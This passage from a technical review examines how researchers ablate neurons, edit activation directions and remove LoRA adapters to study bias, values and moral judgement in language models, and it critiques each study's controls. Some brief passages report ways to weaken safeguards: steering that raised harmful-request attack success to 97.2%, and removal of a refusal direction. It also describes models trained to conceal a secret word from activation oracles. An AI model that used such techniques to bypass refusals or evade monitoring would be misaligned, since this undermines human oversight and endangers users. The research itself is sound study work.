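They used counterfactual ablation. For bias about nationality, they ran a prompt such as "Afghan people are so" and replaced the activations on selected edges with those from "Emirati people are so", because the models had shown no bias about Emiratis. For gender bias, they replaced a profession such as "doctor" with "broadcaster". They used a gradient method to select the top 400 edges in GPT-2 Small, 1,000 in GPT-2 Large and 3,000 in Llama 2. To see what else these edges affect, they also tested the ablated models on judging whether sentences are grammatical and on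 recognising the names of people, places and organisations.

Each cell gives the percentage change in bias, then in grammar judgement, then in name recognition:

| Prompt | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Large | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghan people are so | −35.9 / −22.6 / −20.4 | +8.9 / −3.1 / −6.0 | −9.2 / −2.1 / 0.0 |
| As expected, Afghan people are so | −30.4 / −18.1 / −12.6 | −71.3 / −4.7 / −3.4 | −35.4 / 0.0 / 0.0 |
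| The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded | −21.9 / −0.7 / −2.7 | −2.9 / −6.4 / −0.2 | −28.8 / −5.7 / −6.3 |
| The doctor did a miracle, and everyone praised | −19.9 / −2.6 / −2.8 | −1.2 / −10.0 / −1.2 | −25.0 / −7.1 / −3.9 |

The specificity measure introduced earlier, the effect on the target divided by the sum of the effects on the target and the controls, varies widely across these cases. For the second nationality prompt in Llama 2 it is almost 1, since the other two tasks hardly changed. For the first nationality prompt in GPT-2 Small it is 35.9/78.9, or 0.46. For the "miracle" prompt in GPT-2 Large it is 0.09, because disabling the supposed gender-bias edges harmed grammar judgement far more than it reduced gender bias.

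The results also depend on trivial changes in wording. Adding "As expected" to the start of the prompt turned a rise of 8.9% in GPT-2 Large into a fall of 71.3%, and the most important edges for the two nationality prompts hardly overlapped. Fine-tuning on Shakespeare left the models as biased as before but noticeably changed which edges were most important. It is therefore hard to call any one set of edges the source of a model's nationality bias.

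Chandna and colleagues conclude that bias is concentrated in a few edges and layers. Part of their evidence is that ablating the top 40% of edges cut the bias score by more than 90% in GPT-2 Small and Llama 2, though 40% is not a small share. The score is the total probability of positive words (or male ones, for gender) among the ten most likely next words, so anything that stops the model producing those words will lower it, including general damage to the model. Their main experiments do not ablate random edges for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the drop is specific to the edges they chose.

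### Neurons linked to social values

Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Following the Whispers of Values*, looked for neurons specific to twelve "Chinese Social Values", including patriotism, equality, dedication and the rule of law. They had GPT-4o-mini write stories in English and Chinese, each posing a dilemma with one option that upholds a value and one that violates it. For each value, they used 6,000 stories to find neurons and another 200 to test those neurons. They ran the experiments on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and InternLM3 8B.

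For each neuron, they counted how often it was active while the model read the stories for each value, and turned the twelve frequencies into shares that sum to 1. They then calculated the entropy of those shares:

> entropy = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + … + *p*₁₂ log *p*₁₂)

A neuron's entropy ranges from zero, if it is active for only one of the twelve values, to log 12 (about 2.48), if it is equally active for all of them. Hu and colleagues kept the neurons with the lowest entropy, 1.5% of the total for English and 2% for Chinese. In Llama 3 8B, this is about 6,900 neurons for English and 9,200 for Chinese, spread over the twelve values.

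The researchers set the neurons for one value to zero and asked the model to rate its support for each option as a percentage. Support for the option that upheld the value usually fell, and disabling a value's neurons tended to affect that value more than most others. Mistral's support fell more than Llama's, and Qwen's fell more than InternLM's. The effects also spread to related values. Justice and the rule of law shared many neurons, and disabling the neurons for either one strongly affected the other.

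Hu and colleagues used a lenient test of whether disabling a value's neurons mainly affected that value. They counted the neurons as correctly identified if that value's drop was among the four largest of the twelve. Four of the twelve values would be expected to pass by chance.

Disabling the neurons found with Chinese text had a larger effect than disabling those found with English text. Hu and colleagues suggest that Chinese text gives a stronger signal about Chinese values. That may be right, but they also disabled a third more of the neurons found with Chinese text (2% against 1.5%). They would have needed to disable equal numbers to tell whether the stronger signal explains the difference.

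They do not report disabling random neurons, so some of the drop in support may have come from general damage. If damage makes a model's percentages more arbitrary, support can fall further when it starts high, and Mistral, which fell further than Llama, also began with the highest support for most values. General damage probably doesn't explain everything, because Qwen began with the lowest support and still fell more than InternLM. The twelve sets of neurons also serve as partial controls for one another, since general damage would not affect the matching value more than the others. Disabling random sets of the same size would show how much of each drop came from losing that many neurons.

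Even a clean result would not show what the neurons respond to. The stories used to find the neurons and those used to test them covered the same two conflicts for each value. For dedication, one conflict was between personal interest and social responsibility. The stories used to find the neurons also came with a written explanation of why the value should take priority. A "dedication neuron" could therefore be responding to stories about work, or to the vocabulary of duty.

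### Turning neurons up instead of off

In *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons linked to the four broad groups in Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values: openness to change, self-transcendence, conservation and self-enhancement. They linked fewer than 0.4% of the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to these values, or at most about 57 per layer, mostly in the middle layers.

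The researchers told the model to adopt a value, or its opposite, and had it answer questions about everyday situations. A neuron's score, δ, is the share of prompts on which it was active when the model was told to adopt the value, minus the share when it was told to adopt the opposite. They kept neurons with a δ of at least 3 percentage points in either direction. The 0.4% partly reflects this cut-off, and a lower one would have given more "value neurons". They chose 3 points because text quality levelled off there while the effect on values remained fairly high.

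To strengthen a value, they multiplied the activation of each neuron in favour of it by 1 + 2δ. A neuron active on 60% of the value prompts and 50% of the opposite ones has a δ of 0.1, so its activation grows by a fifth. They also set any positive activation of the opposing neurons to zero. Another model then rated how strongly the answers expressed the four values. Its ratings ranged from 4.08 to 4.68 out of 5 with this edit, compared with 3.65 to 4.42 when they chose neurons by other methods.

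This is evidence that changing these neurons can change the values a model expresses, but it doesn't show that the neurons are necessary. Su and colleagues never disabled only the neurons for a value, and say that for value neurons "deactivation will be meaningless". Their edit in the opposite direction suppresses those neurons but also amplifies the opposing ones, so a fall in the ratings could come from either change.

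Disabling a neuron shows whether a model's existing recommendation depends on it, which amplifying the neuron does not show. Suppose a model recommends the traditional option whenever a sum exceeds 3, and one neuron contributes 0.5 to that sum. If the sum is 2.6, doubling the neuron's output raises it to 3.1 and changes the recommendation, while disabling the neuron lowers it to 2.1 and changes nothing. If the sum is 3.2, disabling the neuron lowers it to 2.7 and changes the recommendation, while doubling its output does not.

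As a control, Su and colleagues compared editing 10 to 50 value neurons with editing the same number of random ones. Only editing the value neurons raised the ratings. But they describe the control only as "the same manipulations", and the size of each edit depends on δ. Most random neurons would have a δ close to zero, so the formula would barely change them. The control is convincing only if the random neurons received multipliers as large as the value neurons did.

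Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing*. They chose neurons whose outputs point along or against a value's direction in the residual stream, and changed each one's activation by the same proportion, usually 90%. In Llama 3 8B, editing 3% of neurons raised the share of answers that expressed achievement from 6% to 52%. Editing an equal number of random neurons in the same way had little effect. This shows that the chosen neurons influence values more than random ones do, though this experiment also edits neurons rather than removing them.

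The same study measured leakage, which is the rise in a value when another value is targeted, divided by its rise when it is targeted directly. For example, if targeting achievement raises the expression of power by 10 points and targeting power raises it by 25, the leakage is 0.4. Leakage averaged 0.40 for neuron editing and 0.67 for an earlier method that adds a direction to the whole residual stream. Neuron editing was more specific, and most of its leakage went to related values.

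### Values shown unprompted and values on request

Telling a model to prioritise a value may activate different neurons from those it uses when it expresses the value unprompted. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, tested this with 26,334 real user queries related to Schwartz's ten basic values. They ran the queries once with no instruction and once with an instruction to prioritise a value. In each condition, they compared the activations behind answers that expressed the value with those behind answers that didn't. This gave each value one direction for unprompted expression and another for prompted expression.

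They then selected the feed-forward neurons whose outputs lay most strongly in the plane formed by the two directions. They classed a neuron as shared if its output pointed within 30 degrees of what the two directions have in common, and as unique to one condition if it pointed within 30 degrees of the difference between them. They found neurons of both kinds.

That alone is weak evidence, because randomly oriented outputs would also fall into each group about a sixth of the time. The intervention is more informative. When Han, Lim and colleagues scaled neurons up, both shared and unique neurons increased the expression of a value, and the shared ones often had the larger effect. The two kinds of unique neurons, prompted and unprompted, also seemed to respond to different things. Unprompted neurons for achievement were active on references to personal projects and overcoming setbacks. Prompted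 neurons for security were more likely to respond to explicit words such as "warning" and "threat".

The two kinds of expression appear to use partly the same neurons. The main text does not report scaling up random neurons. The experiment also did not disable any neurons, so a model might still express its usual values without the shared ones.

The prompted directions also contained a component unrelated to any particular value. Adding the average difference between the prompted and unprompted directions made Llama 3.1 8B much more likely to follow instructions in general, including harmful ones. On one set of harmful requests, the success rate of attacks rose from 13.3% to 97.2%. Su and colleagues found their neurons by telling a model which values to adopt, so some of those neurons may help the model follow instructions about values but play little part in the values it shows by default.

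### Neurons and moral verdicts

Studies of moral judgement itself are fewer and less well controlled. *Mapping Moral Reasoning Circuits in Large Language Models*, a preliminary account of a 2025 conference paper, describes a search for "moral neurons" using pairs of statements from six moral domains. In one pair on care, the first statement calls for helping a stranger in distress and the second permits ignoring the stranger's suffering. A neuron qualified if it was more active for the same side in at least 55 to 60% of pairs and the average difference in activity exceeded a small threshold. As the coin-toss example shows, many neurons can pass this kind of consistency test by luck unless there are many pairs.

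Setting the care neurons to zero made some models' answers less empathetic and more neutral. The effects varied across domains. Some of the sanctity neurons also responded to punctuation or sentence structure, and disabling them sometimes made the text less coherent.

The account gives no effect sizes and no comparison with random neurons. These omissions matter especially because it measures morality with a classifier, trained to tell moral from neutral text, that scores the model's answers before and after the ablation. Damage that makes an answer vaguer could lower its score even if the model's view of the act has not changed. A better test would ask the model for a verdict on each act and also disable random neurons for comparison.

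The 2026 study by Han, Andreas and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, disabled neurons and included moral tasks. But it mainly compared social with non-social tasks, so it cannot show that any neurons are specific to moral judgement.

Liga and Yu (2025), in *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, measured verdicts more directly. They gave Llama 3 8B 284 pairs of unfinished sentences, such as "Helping others is morally" and "Harming others is morally", and compared its scores for permissive endings like "acceptable" and restrictive ones like "wrong". They then picked the neurons in two late layers whose activations differed most between the sentences in a pair, and nudged those activations. Nudging the top neuron in each layer "flipped" 89.1% of pairs, and nudging the top five flipped all of them. Nudging in the opposite direction reversed the effect at almost the same rates.

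A change counted as a flip if it shifted the difference between the two scores by only 0.039, which would take a model evenly split between "acceptable" and "wrong" from 50% to about 51%. Liga and Yu also tried each neuron in both directions where necessary and kept the one that moved the score as intended, so a high success rate is not surprising. They chose the strength of the nudge on the same pairs they used to report the results. Random neurons, tuned in the same way, might have done nearly as well. They list random directions and setting components to zero among their next steps.

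## Removing a direction from the model's activations

Disabling individual neurons is a poor way to remove a property that is spread thinly over thousands of them. Suppose wrongful acts lower each of 1,000 numbers in the residual stream by 0.1, while each number also varies independently by about 1 for other reasons. Any single number is then a poor indicator of whether an act is wrongful. But the sum of all 1,000, divided by √1,000, is about 3.2 lower for wrongful acts and varies by about 1 for other reasons.

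A weighted sum of the model's activations defines a direction, a line in activation space along which a property such as moral goodness appears to vary. Removing the direction deletes that weighted sum and leaves every weighted sum at right angles to it unchanged.

### Finding a direction and taking it out

The usual recipe is a difference of means. The researcher runs the model on two sets of sentences, such as good acts and bad acts, and records the residual stream *x* at one layer. Most studies record it at the last token, where attention has had a chance to gather information from the whole sentence. The researcher then subtracts one average from the other and rescales the result to length 1:

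> *d* = average of *x* over good acts − average of *x* over bad acts
>
> *v* = *d* / length of *d*

The projection of a new sentence onto *v*, written *x·v*, is its position along the direction. To calculate it, multiply the matching entries of *x* and *v* and add up the products. Removal subtracts this part of the activation:

> *x′* = *x* − (*x·v*)*v*

For example, let *x* = (3, 4) and *v* = (1, 0). The projection of *x* onto *v* is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3, so removal gives (3, 4) − 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 4). Some studies subtract the projection twice, which reverses the component along *v* instead of deleting it and gives (3, 4) − 6 × (1, 0) = (−3, 4).

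A difference of means captures every average difference between the two sets, intended or not. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) built a moral direction from 48 sentences about good acts and 48 about bad ones. The good acts include hiding a hunted child and carrying strangers out of a burning building. The bad ones include detonating a nuclear device and releasing a swarm of nanobots, so the two sets also differ in how much advanced technology they mention. As a check, the researchers projected 464 other scenarios onto the direction, and the projections correlated significantly with human moral ratings.

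Researchers also have to choose where to remove the direction, because later layers can write the same information back into the residual stream. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this with a direction that separates requests a model refuses from requests it answers. Zeroing the projection at one layer and one token lowered the refusal rate by 5 percentage points, while removing the direction at every layer and token lowered it by 45 points.

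### Moral value in ratings of grammar and price

Cho and colleagues tested whether models distinguish moral goodness from good grammar and high price. They wrote four versions each of 17 sentences about acts ranging from attacking a crowd to donating a kidney. The versions in this set of 68 differ in their grammatical errors, so that "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" becomes "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes". In a second set of 68, the versions differ in the price of an object in the background. The nurse at the kidney donation wears a $25 Casio in one version and a $39,500 Patek Philippe in another.

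Two groups of 67 native English speakers rated the sentences in the first set from −10 to +10, one group for morality and the other for grammar, with 41 ratings per sentence. The average morality and grammar ratings had a correlation of only 0.05, so the raters distinguished between the two qualities. The second set has no human ratings and uses retail price as its standard, which is almost unrelated to morality by design.

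More than 30 models then rated the same sentences. This table gives correlations for five of them, including the three used in the later interventions:

| Model | Grammar ratings with morality | Grammar ratings with human grammar ratings | Price ratings with morality | Price ratings with true prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
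| Mistral Small 24B | 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

Qwen2.5 7B gave "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" an average grammar rating of −3.77, while people gave it 8.22. Moral content skewed the models' grammar ratings, but their moral ratings followed the human ones closely and hardly varied with grammar or price. The confusion occurred mostly in smaller and open-weight models.

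The wording of the price prompt may explain some of the confusion between price and moral value. The prompt asked models to rate "the sentence" in terms of the object's value, which is slightly different from asking what the object costs. When a clearer prompt told them to ignore moral and emotional connotations, the correlation between price and moral ratings fell from 0.57 to 0.13 in Qwen2.5 72B. In Qwen2.5 7B it fell only from 0.73 to 0.59, so the wording can't fully explain the confusion in that model.

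Cho and colleagues then removed the moral direction at every token, one layer at a time, while the models gave their ratings. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, this cut the correlation with human moral norms from 0.92 to 0.68. At the best layer, it raised the correlation between price ratings and true prices from 0.20 to 0.55, so true prices accounted for 30% of the variation in the ratings, up from 4%. Agreement with human grammar ratings also improved, and Gemma and Mistral showed a similar pattern.

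As controls, the models also rated the size of animals, the temperature of US states and the wetness of different kinds of weather. Intervening on the value directions did not affect these ratings, which is evidence against general damage. The improvement at judging prices is also evidence against it, because damage rarely causes such improvements. However, these controls change only the task. Repeating the experiment with random directions that have projections of a similar size would show whether the effect is specific to the moral direction.

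### What reversing a direction can show

All of these results come from the doubled version, which reverses the moral signal. Single removal did not reliably affect even the moral ratings, where the effect should have been largest, so Cho and colleagues stopped using it. They are unsure why it failed, but suggest that the model may represent morality redundantly or especially strongly.

An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose an expensive object adds 1 to a price rating and a cheap one subtracts 1, while a good act adds 2 and a bad act subtracts 2. With equal numbers of the four combinations, the correlation between ratings and prices depends on how much of the moral signal lies along the direction:

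| Share of the moral signal along the direction | Intact model | After removal | After reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Half of it | 0.45 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

If the direction carries the whole moral signal, removing it eliminates the confusion, while reversing it only inverts the confusion, so that objects near bad acts now seem expensive to the model. Reversal improves the ratings only if some of the moral signal reaches the answer by another route, because the reversed signal then cancels some or all of the rest.

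The results for Qwen2.5 7B fit this second case. If the direction had been the only source of moral information, reversing it should have made the correlation with human moral norms negative, but the correlation stayed at 0.68. Much of the information must therefore have been outside the direction at that layer, or later layers must have restored it. The rise to 0.55 in the price task may then come from cancelling moral information rather than deleting it. The correlation between price and moral ratings after the intervention would help settle this. It should be close to zero if the two parts cancel, and negative if the reversal goes too far.

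The reversal may also have put the model in an unfamiliar state. If bad acts normally have a projection of 9 and good acts 11, the doubled version changes these to −9 and −11. This reverses their order, but both values are far from anything the later layers normally receive. To swap the values within the normal range, the researcher would have to reflect them around their midpoint, 10.

Removing the direction once may have had an effect that the experiment could not detect, because every outcome was a correlation, which would not change if all the ratings shrank uniformly. Each intervention also acted at only one layer, and in Che and Li's refusal test, removal at one layer was far less effective than removal at every layer. A better test of whether the intact model depends on the moral direction would remove it once, at all layers, and measure how far apart the price ratings for good and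 bad acts remain.

The reversal does show that later layers respond to this direction when the model judges prices, and that the response is fairly selective. The finding that intact models mix morality with price doesn't depend on the intervention, because the sentences vary the act and the object independently.

The "moral" direction in Qwen2.5 7B may partly be a direction for pleasant and unpleasant things in general. Cho and colleagues wrote further sets of sentences that are morally neutral but vary in pleasantness, from sinking into a hot bath to finding a dead rat behind a cupboard. In the 7B model, price ratings correlated with pleasantness at 0.85, higher than the 0.73 for morality. When the researchers separated the two qualities as far as they could and controlled for pleasantness, morality still correlated with price ratings at 0.46. The reference ratings for that test came from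 another model, Claude Opus 4.8, and not from people. In Qwen2.5 72B, pleasantness mattered little (0.11, against 0.57 for morality).

### Directions and features for moral foundations

A direction from bad acts to good ones represents morality as a single scale. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* instead uses one direction for each of five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each comes from about 200 scenarios, and the researchers subtract the average activation for scenarios about social convention. The care direction therefore separates concerns about care from concerns about convention, rather than kind acts from cruel ones, so removing it would test something different from removing the direction in *Value Entanglement*.

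The researchers projected Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation onto the directions at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, to see where these concerns become distinct. They measured how far the projections of one foundation's posts, such as care, would have to shift to match those of other posts. In Llama, this distance was low to moderate up to layer 24 and rose sharply in the last four layers. At the best layer for each foundation, it reached 1.71 for care and 0.90 for sanctity. Fairness posts were clearly separated from other posts in Qwen but only weakly in Llama, where the difference sometimes had the wrong sign.

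The study also breaks the directions into smaller pieces with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, simpler network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

> *x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*

Each *d* is a dictionary direction, called a feature, each *f* is that feature's strength on the current text, and *b* is a constant. Training forces almost all the strengths to be zero at any one time. This is meant to make each feature stand for something a person can recognise, whereas an ordinary neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

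The researchers picked the features most closely aligned with each foundation's direction. They then had GPT-5.1 describe the web text that most activated each feature, and checked the descriptions by hand. In Llama, the care features included some for physical suffering and others for emotional distress. The features matched the foundations most closely at layer 16, about halfway through the model, but the Reddit posts separated best at the end. Where the model represents care therefore depends on the measure.

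The effect of deleting a feature may depend on the autoencoder that produced it, even when the feature has a clear description. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied simple features, each active on a single word and its variants. Deleting one lowered the model's score for its word in 178 of 208 combinations of model, autoencoder and layer. On the same model, though, deletion did lasting harm with two families of autoencoders and very little with a third, where the word returned to within a factor of two of its original rank at least 96% of the time. Features for care or authority are harder to match between autoencoders than features for single words, and are probably no more stable.

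To test whether the moral directions affect answers, *Tracing Moral Foundations* added multiples of them to the residual stream and had the model complete a moral questionnaire. In Llama, each unit added raised the score for care by 0.239, fairness by 0.191, sanctity by 0.187, loyalty by 0.081 and authority by 0.041. Steering did not noticeably lower scores on a test of general knowledge. The paper suggests that loyalty and authority respond less to steering because safety training made helpfulness and obedience part of the model's idea of ordinary convention, which is subtracted when the directions are computed. This is a guess, because the paper did not test the base models.

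Steering with the ten best-matching features raised the slope for authority to 0.234, almost six times the earlier figure, and the slope for loyalty to 0.301. The increase for authority is hard to interpret because the two methods use different units of strength. Steering with a whole direction adds multiples of a vector of length 1, while steering with features sets them to multiples of their highest normal activation. In Qwen, the whole directions usually worked better.

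Directions for different moral foundations also overlap, which limits how specific a removal can be. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* measures overlap by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In a small OLMo model, the average was 0.26 for pairs of moral foundations and 0.013 for pairs of non-moral concepts such as tense and formality. At the last layer, the loyalty and authority directions had a cosine of 0.415, so removing one would delete about 17% (0.415²) of the other's squared length. The overlap can also be with something other than a moral concern. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, found that removing a political-sensitivity direction left three of four models accurate but made the fourth give false answers.

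### Adding a direction compared with removing one

Steering adds the same amount to every activation, so it leaves the differences between prompts unchanged. If two prompts have activations (3, 4) and (5, 4), subtracting 3 from the first number gives (0, 4) and (2, 4), and later layers can still use the difference. Removal sets the first number to 0 in both, giving (0, 4) each time. Steering towards less care therefore does not remove care, even though both may lower the same score. The main experiments in *Tracing Moral Foundations* only add directions and features, so they show that these directions and features can change moral answers, but not that the models normally depend on them.

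Che and Li measured how far a direction's sufficiency and necessity can diverge. They used a direction that separates questions about things a model knows, such as a famous film, from questions about things it doesn't, which models more often decline to answer. To test sufficiency, they replaced the projection in a question about something familiar with the projection from a matched question about something unfamiliar. To test necessity, they put the familiar question's projection into the unfamiliar one, which removes the "unfamiliar" signal. Both tests therefore used only values from real prompts.

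| Model | Normal gap in how often the model declines | Share reproduced by installing the signal | Share eliminated by removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.75 points | 89% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 27.70 points | 27% | 61% |

In Llama, installing the signal made the model decline about 40 points more often, but removing it lowered the rate by only about 3. The direction is nearly sufficient for declining, yet the model hardly depends on it at that layer and token. Gemma depends more on its direction, but also on other information. Llama's direction would look more important than Gemma's in a steering experiment alone, but less important in a removal experiment alone.

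Steering can also work by pushing the model into states it never normally enters. Che and Li repeated an earlier experiment on a Gemma feature that is active on unfamiliar names. Strong steering along this feature made the model decline 79% of the time, up from 33%. They then changed the feature at a single token. Setting it to a high value within its normal range made a difference of 1.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero, while setting it to the extreme value that steering had produced made a difference of 12 points. Studies of moral directions rarely report how the strength of their steering compares with the normal range, so some of their largest effects may also come from pushing the model into abnormal states.

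Removing a direction can only reveal its effect on behaviour the model already shows. In *The Pain Axis* (2026), adding a "pain" direction made models express distress. Removing it from everything that writes to the residual stream did not change their usual replies to 100 conversations involving insults, rejection and similar treatment. If the models already keep distress out of their text, removing the direction cannot visibly reduce it.

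Few studies of moral directions have tried both removing and adding them. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* does both in OLMo-2 7B, with 48 prompts. Removing a moral foundation's direction harmed text about that foundation more than text about the others, and the gap grew from 0.12 at layer 4 to 0.32 at layer 14. Adding the direction had the opposite effect, with a gap of 0.08 at strength 1 and 3.59 at strength 20. The study describes these results as preliminary and includes no comparison with random directions.

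*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) makes that comparison, though for a behaviour unrelated to morality, in which the model's replies "derail". Adding the direction made replies derail. Removing it at all 80 layers cut derailed replies from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the experiment, and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction changed the wording of most replies but left the behaviour in place. This is good evidence that the model uses the direction, although the replies that still derailed must have had some other cause.

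## Switching off fine-tuning adapters

Researchers have to find a neuron or a direction before they can remove it, and much of the uncertainty in the experiments so far comes from that search. Fine-tuning with LoRA avoids this problem because the adapter holds everything the model learned during fine-tuning separately from the original weights.

### How LoRA changes a model

*LoRA* (2021) introduced the method because retraining all 175 billion weights of GPT-3 for every new task, and running a separate copy for each, was prohibitively expensive. LoRA trains two small matrices beside each frozen weight matrix that it adapts. If *W*₀ is an original weight matrix, the fine-tuned model uses

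> *W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

The matrix *A* has *r* rows and one column per input, and *B* has one row per output and *r* columns. The adapter's rank is *r*, which the researcher keeps small, and *α* is a constant that scales the update. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as an example of a layer's width and uses a rank of 8. A matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, while *A* and *B* together have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

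The product *BA* is a sum of *r* pieces, each made from one row of *A* and the matching column of *B*. The row's dot product with the input measures how far the input points in the row's direction, and the piece adds the column, multiplied by that number, to the output. If the dot product is 2 and the column is (0, 3), the piece adds (0, 6), before scaling by *α*/*r*. It adds nothing when the input is at right angles to the row.

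Setting *B* to zero in every layer removes the second term and leaves *W*₀, which restores the original model exactly, but only if fine-tuning changed nothing besides the adapter. Some software merges the adapter into the original weights to save time. Subtracting it again can leave small rounding errors, so it's safer to keep a copy of *W*₀.

Removing a whole adapter also avoids the choice of replacement value, because an adapter's effect is usually zero when its training starts. Removal returns every layer to the weights it had then, so the result is a working model.

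### What removing a whole adapter shows

If the adapted model and the base model answer the same prompts under the same settings, the adapter accounts for the whole difference between their answers. Suppose a model gives self-interested reasons in 85% of its answers with an adapter and in 20% without it. The adapter caused the 65-point increase but not the original 20%.

This is a stronger attribution than almost any result for neurons or heads, but it gives little information about what the model learned. Training examples that defend cheating, for instance, may also be longer than the model's usual answers, mention reputation often and assume that other people are hostile. The model can learn any of these patterns during fine-tuning, and setting *B* to zero removes them all at once. To separate them, the researcher has to change the training, for example by retraining without some of the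 examples or by comparing two adapters whose data differ in only one respect.

An adapter may teach the base model something new, or it may make the model do by default what it could already do when asked. Removing the adapter reverses the change in both cases, so the reversal doesn't show which one happened.

### Removing part of an adapter

A researcher can also try to find where in the network the learned change takes effect by removing the adapter from some layers, from one type of module (attention or feed-forward), or one rank at a time by deleting a column of *B* and the matching row of *A*. These partial removals are harder to interpret because training adjusted all the parts together.

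Suppose a base model rates an act 6 and the correct rating in the training data is 8. After fine-tuning, the adapter's feed-forward part adds 5 and its attention part subtracts 3, for a total of 8. Removing the attention part gives 11, and removing the feed-forward part gives 3. Both are further from 8 than the base model's 6. Training is based only on the error of the combined result, so neither part has to be useful by itself.

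Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, tested partial removal on an adapter for reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. Their adapter had a rank of 1 and less than 0.03% as many weights as the model, but it achieved 73 to 90% of the improvement that came from retraining every weight. They then removed either all its attention parts or all its feed-forward parts. Converted into numbers of correct answers, the results were:

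| Benchmark | Questions | Base model | Full adapter | Without attention parts | Without feed-forward parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 30 | 7 | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| MATH500 (maths problems) | 500 | 417 | 455 | 450 | 422 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 198 | 97 | 115 | 102 | 100 |

With the adapter's feed-forward parts switched off, the model scored lower than the base model on AIME, which suggests that a partial adapter can be worse than none. The evidence is thin, because the difference is three problems out of 30 and the model still scored slightly higher than the base model on the other two benchmarks.

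On MATH500, removing the attention parts reduced the number of correct answers by 5 and removing the feed-forward parts reduced it by 33, which add up to the adapter's gain of 38. On GPQA-Diamond the losses were 13 and 15, a total of 28, although the whole adapter had gained only 18. On AIME they were 4 and 11, a total of 15, compared with a gain of 8. The benchmarks are small, but one would expect the combined losses to exceed the gain if the parts depend on each other. Dividing the credit between them would then make no sense, because the shares would add up to more than 100%.

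The feed-forward parts mattered more on all three benchmarks, but they also contain about three times as many weights as the attention parts, because Qwen's feed-forward matrices are much wider.

When Ward and colleagues removed the adapter from one layer at a time, the model's output changed most for layers 44, 45, 46 and 62, out of 64. They also found that many of the adapter's directions were active on recognisable things, such as the word "Wait" at the start of a second thought. But adding those directions to the model gave inconclusive results and had no noticeable effect without more than 50 times the normal strength, so it's unclear what they contribute.

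### When removing a part improves the behaviour

Removing part of an adapter can also increase the behaviour that the full adapter makes possible. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) studied activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hint at a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without ever writing it. They then trained an oracle on each copy's activations and asked it to name the word.

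In the main comparison, oracles did worst when they were trained on a model with the same secret word, although one might expect an oracle to be best at reading the model it was trained on. They named the word 35% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with other secret words and 94% for an oracle trained on the original Qwen.

To find out where this failure arose, Bersia and Gaintseva set *B* to zero in six layers of the oracle at a time. They measured the probability that the oracle gave to the secret word, relative to its probability with the full adapter. The ranges cover five oracles, one for each word:

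| Layers without the adapter | Relative probability of the secret word |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.00 |
| 6–11 | 0.54–0.69 |
| 12–17 | 1.17–2.71 |
| 18–23 | 1.53–2.97 |
| 24–29 | 1.06–1.45 |
| 30–35 | 0.77–1.07 |
| All | close to 0 |

The adapter as a whole helps the oracle name the word, but its updates in the middle layers make the word less likely. Removing the whole adapter would show only the overall effect. For "wave", removing the adapter from layers 18 to 23 raised the probability from 0.13 to about 0.37.

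Bersia and Gaintseva conclude that the middle layers divert information about the word on its way to the output. That may be right, but they tested each oracle only on its own word, with 20 sets of activations. Removing the same layers might also make other words easier to name, or improve an oracle that has no blind spot. The result for layers 12 to 17 is another reason for caution because, according to the paper, the other model's activations enter the oracle at layer 18. The earlier layers therefore cannot be suppressing information from those activations. Their updates must affect the answer in some other way, perhaps by changing how the oracle processes the question.

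### Large updates and important updates

A large fine-tuning update to a layer can have little effect on a model's output, so researchers can't replace these experiments by looking for the layers that changed most. Suri, Baskar and Manocha (2026) tested this in *FRAMES2LORA* with an unusual kind of adapter. Their system takes a video and generates a rank-16 adapter, which lets a small vision-language model answer questions about the video without being given the video. They removed the adapter from one layer at a time and measured how much less probable a reference description of the video became. Some early layers had large updates but hardly mattered, while several later layers mattered more.

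In LoRA's formula, an update has an effect only when the input has a component along a row of *A*, so a large update may do almost nothing on the prompts in a test. Later layers may also cancel what the update adds or leave it unused.

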